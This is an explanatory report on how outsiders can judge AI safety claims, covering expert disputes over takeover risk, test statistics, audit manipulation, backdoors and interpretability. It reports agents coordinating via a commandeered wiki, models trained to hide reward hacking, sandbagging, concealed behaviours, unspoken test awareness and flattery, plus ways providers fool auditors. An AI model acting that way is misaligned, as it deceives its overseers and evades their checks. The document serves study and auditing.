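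Agreement among the people raising the alarm is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Axios's sources come from a small community in which colleagues discuss the same incidents. An engineer who only heard that a model evaded its controls adds hardly any evidence to the account of one who watched it happen, and readers of an anonymous account can rarely tell whether the source was a witness. If staff at both companies separately saw the same behaviour in different models, that would be much stronger evidence. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton voiced similar fears at the lectures, but Hinton organised the series, so his agreement with his speaker is not very surprising. The sceptics have the same problem on a smaller scale, since Narayanan and Kapoor write together and count for little more than one opinion. Surveys reach many more experts, but people who have read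 the same papers are not fully independent either.

Agreement is more informative when it comes from opponents, because they have less reason than most to copy each other. Narayanan, a critic of the AI industry's predictions, thinks that human control could break down if AI systems improved themselves in a loop with no people involved. He welcomes a statement from OpenAI, which makes such predictions, that it should not pursue this until it can do so safely.

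Credentials are easy to look up but do little to settle this dispute. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Before that, at OpenAI, he invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, calls him one of the world's most respected and qualified AI safety researchers. But Häggström already thought that enormous changes might be months away, so his praise isn't independent of the view in dispute. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton. He and Christiano are both clearly experts, but no institution certifies anyone in predicting AI takeovers. Readers have to trust that the journalist checked who Axios's unnamed sources are.

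### Who gains from fear, and who from reassurance

Many critics suspect that AI companies profit by making their products sound dangerous. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) discusses claims about self-improving AI alongside Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also points out that METR, an outside evaluator whose estimates support some of those claims, has close ties to the industry. The suspicion is reasonable, because a system powerful enough to take over the world also sounds able to do a great deal of paid work, and strict safety rules may be harder on small competitors than on large companies. In *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) report that Anthropic's shares closed 17% up on their first day. The warnings evidently didn't scare investors away, though the rise doesn't show that the warnings attracted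 them.

The charge fits executives better than it fits the other people raising the alarm. Some of Mills's sources said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is unlikely to be an attempt to advertise their employers. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026), who is sceptical of the whole debate, mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Goldman warns that an entire research community can share a bias, and companies that talk a lot about catastrophe probably attract people who already fear it.

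Christiano has interests on both sides. He has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, yet he wants AI companies to immediately stop work on better algorithms, which can't be welcome to OpenAI. He also runs a safety research organisation, whose work becomes more important if he is right.

Other critics accuse companies of playing risks down, and companies have equally plausible reasons to do so. Admitting that a model is out of control can delay sales, invite regulation and lead to lawsuits. Rike and Buchanan report that California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it.

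A company can both exaggerate the power of its future AI and understate the problems with its current products. An executive risks little by making grand statements about future AI, and they may please investors, while a detailed account of a recent failure can bring a lawsuit. Outsiders should therefore discount the grand statements and take damaging admissions more seriously. They should also discount reassurances, especially about a product on sale.

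A bad motive is a reason to stop relying on a speaker, but it isn't evidence that the speaker is wrong. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the executives' warnings may be self-serving but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The sceptics also have something at stake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced that they had renamed their newsletter after their thesis and would expand it into a book for 2027. Their stake is trivial compared with that of a company that hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion, but these public commitments would make it embarrassing for them to change their minds.

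### Waiting for the predictions to come true

Track records, Goldman's favourite evidence, are least useful where the stakes are highest, because nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers. Kapoor and Narayanan found major flaws in models that claimed to predict civil wars, according to the Carnegie Endowment's introduction to a podcast interview with Kapoor. This shows that they are good at exposing exaggerated claims about AI. Christiano's training method shows that he understands how to build AI, but neither achievement is a record of forecasting takeovers.

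Waiting a year won't help much in judging who is right. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's 10% estimate of a takeover and a sceptic's estimate of zero are equally likely to be correct. If the year passes without a takeover, their confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because he also thought that was by far the most likely outcome. A takeover would show that the sceptic was wrong, but too late for the information to be useful.

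Smaller predictions make better tests, provided the two sides disagree about them. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists expectations that both camps share, for example that AI systems will remain unsuitable through at least 2029 for work that demands very high reliability. That prediction can't show which camp is the better judge, because both made it. A more useful test is whether there will be a sudden jump as AI takes over nearly all tasks. Narayanan predicts there won't be, while Christiano thinks an extremely rapid change is quite possible. Outsiders may be able to see who was closer by late 2027, if AI companies publish enough about their progress.

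Legislators may have to act before then, but they don't always need to know which expert is right. Narayanan thinks closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than superintelligence, so a rule that keeps people involved in AI development could appeal to both sides. A halt to work on new algorithms is harder to agree on, because it would be very expensive if the sceptics are right.

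## What testing from outside can and cannot show

A person who doesn't want to take an expert's word about an AI system can test it without understanding how it works. Anyone can send a chatbot a thousand questions and count the bad answers, but working out what a good result proves is harder.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot *n* questions and finds nothing dangerous in the answers. If every answer has the same probability *p* of being dangerous, and one answer doesn't affect the next, the probability of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a run like that very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

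(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The hospital's limit of 1 in 100 after 300 clean summaries came from this rule.

If 10,000 tests of a chatbot find no dangerous failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then have a billion conversations with the chatbot, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 300,000 of them going dangerously wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

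Testing is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A single dangerous answer among the 10,000 would raise the limit only to about 4.7 in 10,000, but it would prove that the failure can happen and give engineers an example to study.

In practice the limit is often too low. If a tester produces 10,000 questions by rewording the same 100, the results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the limit near 3%. If the person or program grading the answers recognises only half of the dangerous ones, the limit doubles. Strictly speaking, the tester also has to start again whenever the company updates the model.

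A more serious problem is that the rule covers only the kind of use that the tests sampled. Suppose 1% of real conversations are in languages that the tester didn't try, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one in ten of them. A billion conversations would then include a million failures, more than three times the supposed limit, yet 10,000 tests in English could still find none. More tests in English wouldn't reveal these failures. People who want to cause harm make the mismatch worse, because they search for the rare wording that works and share it with others.

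The best remedy is to draw test questions at random from real conversations, which developers can do but outsiders mostly can't. Even developers miss faults that users soon notice. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a blog post by Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside models, describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but the problem became apparent only from users' reports.

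Someone also has to grade the answers. To show that its assistant makes fewer than one dangerous omission in 10,000 summaries, the invented hospital would need doctors to check 30,000 summaries against the full records and find no such omission. Those summaries are 60 days of the assistant's entire output, and checking them at ten minutes per record would take 5,000 hours.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

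Testers can learn more from a small sample of questions if they measure how likely each one is to produce a bad answer. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal hundreds of times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a question produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If people ask 10,000 questions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, no single question looks dangerous, but there is a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer.

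Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that larger samples usually contain a worse question, and that the logarithm of the worst question's probability of getting a harmful answer shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in the sample. In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, so it should fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

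To check the method, the researchers had a model write large numbers of questions meant to elicit instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method's predictions were too low 72% of the time. Predictions that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

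For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer containing a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst question would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts.

These forecasts are useful, but they don't solve the problem of unrepresentative tests. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may start using models in new ways. Their large samples were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, whereas a billion conversations is a million times as many as 1,000 tests. They could also usually read the exact probability the model gave to each word. An outsider without that access would have to ask each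 question hundreds of times.

### When the company can tailor its answers

These calculations assume that the system treats a tester like anyone else. A company with something to hide can make the system treat testers differently and attach misleading explanations to its decisions.

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that hides the real reasons for its AI system's decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour, but tells one of them that the problem is their white shoes. The person can confirm that their shoes are white, but can't see whether the bouncer lets in other people with white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user of a remote AI service who sees only one decision and its explanation similarly can't tell whether the service relied on a forbidden characteristic such as age. There is always some fair rule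 that would have given the same result in that one case, and the company can present that rule as its reason.

Applicants can expose a lie about the reasons for a decision by comparing their cases. If two applicants are identical except for their age and get different decisions, age must have mattered. To estimate how hard it is to find such a pair, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They swapped four sensitive characteristics between customers: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. Swapping all four changed the credit decision in 4.25% of cases, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

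Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that there is no discrimination. By the formula above, these figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% would take about 107 and 1,700 pairs. A campaign group could run that many tests if the service let it, but someone applying for one loan could not. The company can also limit how many queries a user sends, or block users who send too many.

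Official audits have a similar weakness. Auditors often test for discrimination by comparing how often a system approves people from different groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider may need to falsify very few answers to pass. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 men, of whom the system approves 60%, and 50 women, of whom it approves 40%. The provider can make the rates equal by changing only ten of the 1,050 answers, so that ten more women appear to be approved. Even if the auditor secretly knows the system's true answers for 20 of these people, chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that none of those ten women is among them.

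Auditors have some defences. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) mentions checking answers against an independent source, hiding the audit questions among many others so that the provider can't identify them, and requiring a cryptographic proof of fairness instead of asking questions. More simply, auditors can test through ordinary customer accounts without telling the company, although its terms of service may forbid this.

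### Faults that no practical inspection can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism in a system. Someone who knows its secret can change the system's output by slightly changing the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. Meanwhile, the company sells applicants a way to guarantee approval, such as slightly changing the amount they ask for.

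Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model that sorts inputs into categories and hide it from black-box testing. Even an inspector who could query both the original model and the altered one could not find, in any realistic amount of time, a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message is genuine.

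The paper also proves that white-box inspection can fail even if the inspector has the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers generally assume. The proof covers only a few simple training methods, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to others.

Neither result is evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a cruder method, such as only corrupting the training data, would probably leave detectable traces. But the proofs show that even a thorough inspection of a finished model cannot always protect a buyer from the company that trained it. It is also harder to certify that a model is robust against small malicious changes to its inputs, because a robust model and a backdoored one can be indistinguishable in every practical test.

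The paper's remedies therefore try to avoid the need for detection. A customer can demand proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, and can supply the random numbers it uses. This works only if the customer knows which procedure to ask for, and many buyers hire a developer because they lack that knowledge. A customer can also add random noise to every input, which may disable the backdoor unless its maker planned for it. A little extra training is less reliable, since some backdoors survive it. In 2025, Goldwasser and three colleagues published another paper on removing backdoors without detecting them. A regulator worried about sabotage should inspect the model and also ask who trained it and how.

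### What more access is worth to an auditor

Many researchers think auditors need to do more than ask a model questions. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), auditors with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, study a model's internal activity and retrain it to see what else it can do. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. It concludes that readers can't interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

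*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places more emphasis on the benefits of black-box access and treats it as the minimum for any audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and makes tests easy to repeat. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a dishonest provider can give auditors different answers from those other users get.

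Researchers can measure the value of access with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and other groups try to find it. In a prominent 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its own scoring and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. In another 2025 game, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access wasn't enough to identify them.

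Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent that could question a model over many turns and use various tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it when asked. Some versions gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and others subtly favoured Russian interests in policy discussions. After each investigation, the agent submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with the model.

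With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools for examining internal activity helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more effectively to conceal the behaviour, they made results slightly worse. Almost nothing worked on the hardest models, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

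The agent sometimes had the right clue and failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool picked out internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A tool meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

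The success rates probably make auditing look easier than it is. The agent was told there was something to find, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor with ten suspicions has to work out which, if any, are true. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the faults they implanted may be easier to find than faults that emerge by accident.

White-box access may still be useful. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might get more from the same clues. The most successful "black-box" tools also required control over the raw text that the model continues, which members of the public usually don't have when they type into a chat window.

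### Reading a model's internal activity

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. Their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer models completely, which would have removed much of the opacity that Burrell described. Two leading teams have now turned to more immediate goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced this change at Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar one at Anthropic a year later. Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months.

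This is partly because a model's output is becoming less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

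One newer technique translates a model's internal activity into ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the original information. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so a fluent description can still be wrong. For this reason, the researchers used other methods to check the descriptions in their case studies.

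This kind of tool matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic used the technique in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. A tester who read only the model's answers would have missed these cases.

Outsiders can do some interpretability research on open models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that studying individual neurons, the small computing units inside a network, helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in modified models. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A black-box tester would see only that the model now did badly on hazardous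 questions, and might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Interpretability is already useful, but nobody can yet certify a model as safe by looking inside it. Anthropic uses interpretability-based monitors on models in public use, though Lindsey says these monitors aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### What mathematical proof can guarantee

Engineers can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible in conventional software, in which case the 3/n rule does not apply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

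The project started from existing "fuzzing" tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements about all possible inputs up to 64 megabytes and proved them, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian-language technology news site. A file of that size contains more than 500 million bits, so no tester could try every possible input. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory fault in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text.

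The proofs are about 180 million lines long, but nobody has to read them or trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate program called a proof checker checks every step. This makes a proof unusually good evidence for outsiders, since anyone with the proof, the code and the checker can confirm the result without relying on the company's honesty.

Even so, a checked proof applies only to its own mathematical model of the program and its own specification, the statement of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a company that verifies software. A library that never makes a memory error can still return the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove.

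That difficulty is much greater for the behaviour of a language model. Engineers can state exactly what counts as a memory error and must never happen, but nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous medical answer or a misleading summary, and without one there is nothing to prove. The weights of a large model also don't divide into parts with separate, known purposes that a proof could handle one at a time. Researchers can prove some narrow facts about small networks, for example that no slight change to a particular photograph will alter its label, but such proofs are far from a guarantee about everything a chatbot might say.

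Proofs can still help with the ordinary software around a model. The hospital's vendor could prove that its program either passes every note to the model or displays a warning when the notes are too long. This would rule out one possible reason for the missing bleeding episode, but it would not guarantee that the model mentions the bleeding once it has the note.

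## Experiments on what users understand

Most people who rely on an AI system never test it formally. They read an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and decide whether to believe it. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them problems with known solutions. The researchers count how often people accept a wrong answer from the AI, which is called *overreliance*, and how often people reject a right one. Several of the most informative experiments used older models, and those models' error rates are a poor guide to current products, but the findings about people are probably less out of date.

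### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil used the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they can.

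Part of the fall in ratings may be a statistical artefact. Someone whose first rating is unusually high, partly by chance, tends to give a lower second rating whatever happens in between. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes to this artefact part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, a related finding that most non-experts overestimate their abilities, and notes that researchers disagree about how large that part is. The artefact is unlikely to explain all of Rozenblit and Keil's result, because people overestimated themselves less on capital cities, film plots and recipes, where ratings should also vary by chance.

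One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. This person wants instructions, and a lecture on radio waves would annoy them. This confusion is easy with chatbots because anyone who can type can use one.

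In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion among people given explanations of an AI model. They showed people without technical training how much each piece of information had contributed to the model's individual predictions, first in supervised sessions with 40 participants and then online with 107. Participants were less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested them on it.

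### Seeing how a simple model works

If people overrate their understanding of complicated systems, they should find a simple, fully visible one easier to judge. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model. The simpler version used two facts about each apartment. It started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw this formula, and others saw only the price it produced. Two more groups used a version with eight facts, again with or without the formula. The versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

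In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who had the eight-fact version without its formula. But they followed its predictions no more closely, although doing so would have helped, because the model was usually more accurate than its users.

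The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was meant to test whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they would be worth to most buyers. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though they were in a good position to notice the problem. The effect was modest. The paper's test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second and fourth. If one person from each group priced the apartment, the one who had seen the formula would stay closer to the model's mistake roughly 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if seeing the formula made no difference.

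Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan, and their later experiments fit this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were told in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This helped people correct the model's error, and with the warning, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't.

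People missed the mistake even though the model had none of the complexity that worried Burrell and the researchers hid nothing, which suggests that disclosure alone doesn't solve the problem of opacity. However, the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a dollar or two, and an estate agent might have done better. The researchers had found a case the model would get wrong by reading the formula and noticing how much it added to the price for each bathroom. So the formula was useful to people with the time and the motive to look for faults, such as auditors, but most users are not in that position.

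### Judging a language model's answers

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. These probabilities are a rough measure of the model's confidence, but ordinary chatbot users see only fluent prose. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability the model gives to each option. These probabilities are often fairly well calibrated, meaning that when the model gives its answer a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time.

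Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge whether a language model's answers are right. Each of 301 American participants read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

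The models' usual explanations conveyed very little of the information the models had about which answers to doubt. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the explanations favoured the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Participants were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, but it is harder to say by how much because the researchers deliberately included many questions that were difficult for the models. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly, and PaLM 2 only 50%. A participant who sensibly assumed that the models were about as reliable as usual would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

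In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the answers. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind contained only the answer and a statement of how confident the model was. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. Yet the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who thought they knew a lot about a subject were no better at judging the answers than the others.

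Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Companies train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long and detailed ones, so models may learn to write persuasively whether or not they are right. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so users will see fewer mistakes, but those who judge answers by length and fluency will still have trouble spotting the remaining mistakes.

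### Guessing what else a model can do

People also have to decide which tasks to give a model. They usually generalise from what they have seen it do, as they would with a new colleague. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) show that this habit can make a more capable model less useful.

In their example, one model can only do arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but someone who has watched it solve an advanced problem will naturally trust it with basic ones and get wrong answers. The same person would use the first model only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

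To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well when people would change it. Its predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

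Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with the real abilities of eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. If a person gives a model probability *b* of answering correctly, the score is *b* when the model is right and α × (1 − *b*) when it is wrong. A higher α gives mistaken trust more weight. At α = 1, mistaken trust counts as much as a missed opportunity. At α = 99, the score suits someone who would use the model only if they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly. The researchers rescaled the average so that a perfect score is 1.

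GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at α = 1 (0.569) but lowest at α = 99 (0.379), where the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. GPT-4 could do more, but people were also more likely to trust it with questions it would get wrong.

The ranking is weak evidence, however. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are a model's predictions of what people would think after seeing a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds. The calculus example is more convincing than the scores, because it only requires that a model's strengths don't follow the human pattern. In one of the real cases the researchers found, Llama 2, an open model, correctly worked out a question about household saving and then failed at simple arithmetic that survey respondents had expected it to get right.

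### Experienced programmers and their own speed

Most of the people in these experiments were amateurs new to the system. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, found that even experts who use a tool for weeks in their own work can badly misjudge it.

The trial followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before starting, they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available at the time.

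The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Forecasts by outside experts were even less accurate. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The programmers were reasonably good at judging time. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, and the times in the analysis came from their own reports. But none of them could see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Each programmer completed only about 15 tasks, some much harder than others, and a difference of 19% is easy to miss among so few. Screen recordings also showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking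 things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said this took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

The 19% figure is now out of date. It applied to experts on projects they knew extremely well, using tools from early 2025, and METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

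METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial had lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

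The follow-up measured speed, so it doesn't show whether programmers have become better at judging it. Other evidence suggests they still exaggerate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, which METR considers the better question, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the medians may not be typical, but the low response rate seems unlikely to explain these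 two cases.

Measuring the real effect is getting harder as fewer people are willing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning them different models. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the experiment can only compare one model with another.

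The invented hospital could still compare work done with and without AI, which METR has struggled to do. Asking doctors whether the summarising assistant saves them time would mostly show whether they like it. The hospital would get a much better answer by switching the assistant on and off at random for different clinics and timing the work.

### When people do catch the mistakes

Some experiments have had more encouraging results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often accept AI answers because checking them is too much work. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants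 also saw its proposed route highlighted, and the route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On large, 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The estimated difference in the paper's statistical model was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. If this is in log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were almost six times as high without the highlighted route.

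The kind of explanation mattered as well. When the researchers wrote out the route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version. People were also more careful when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

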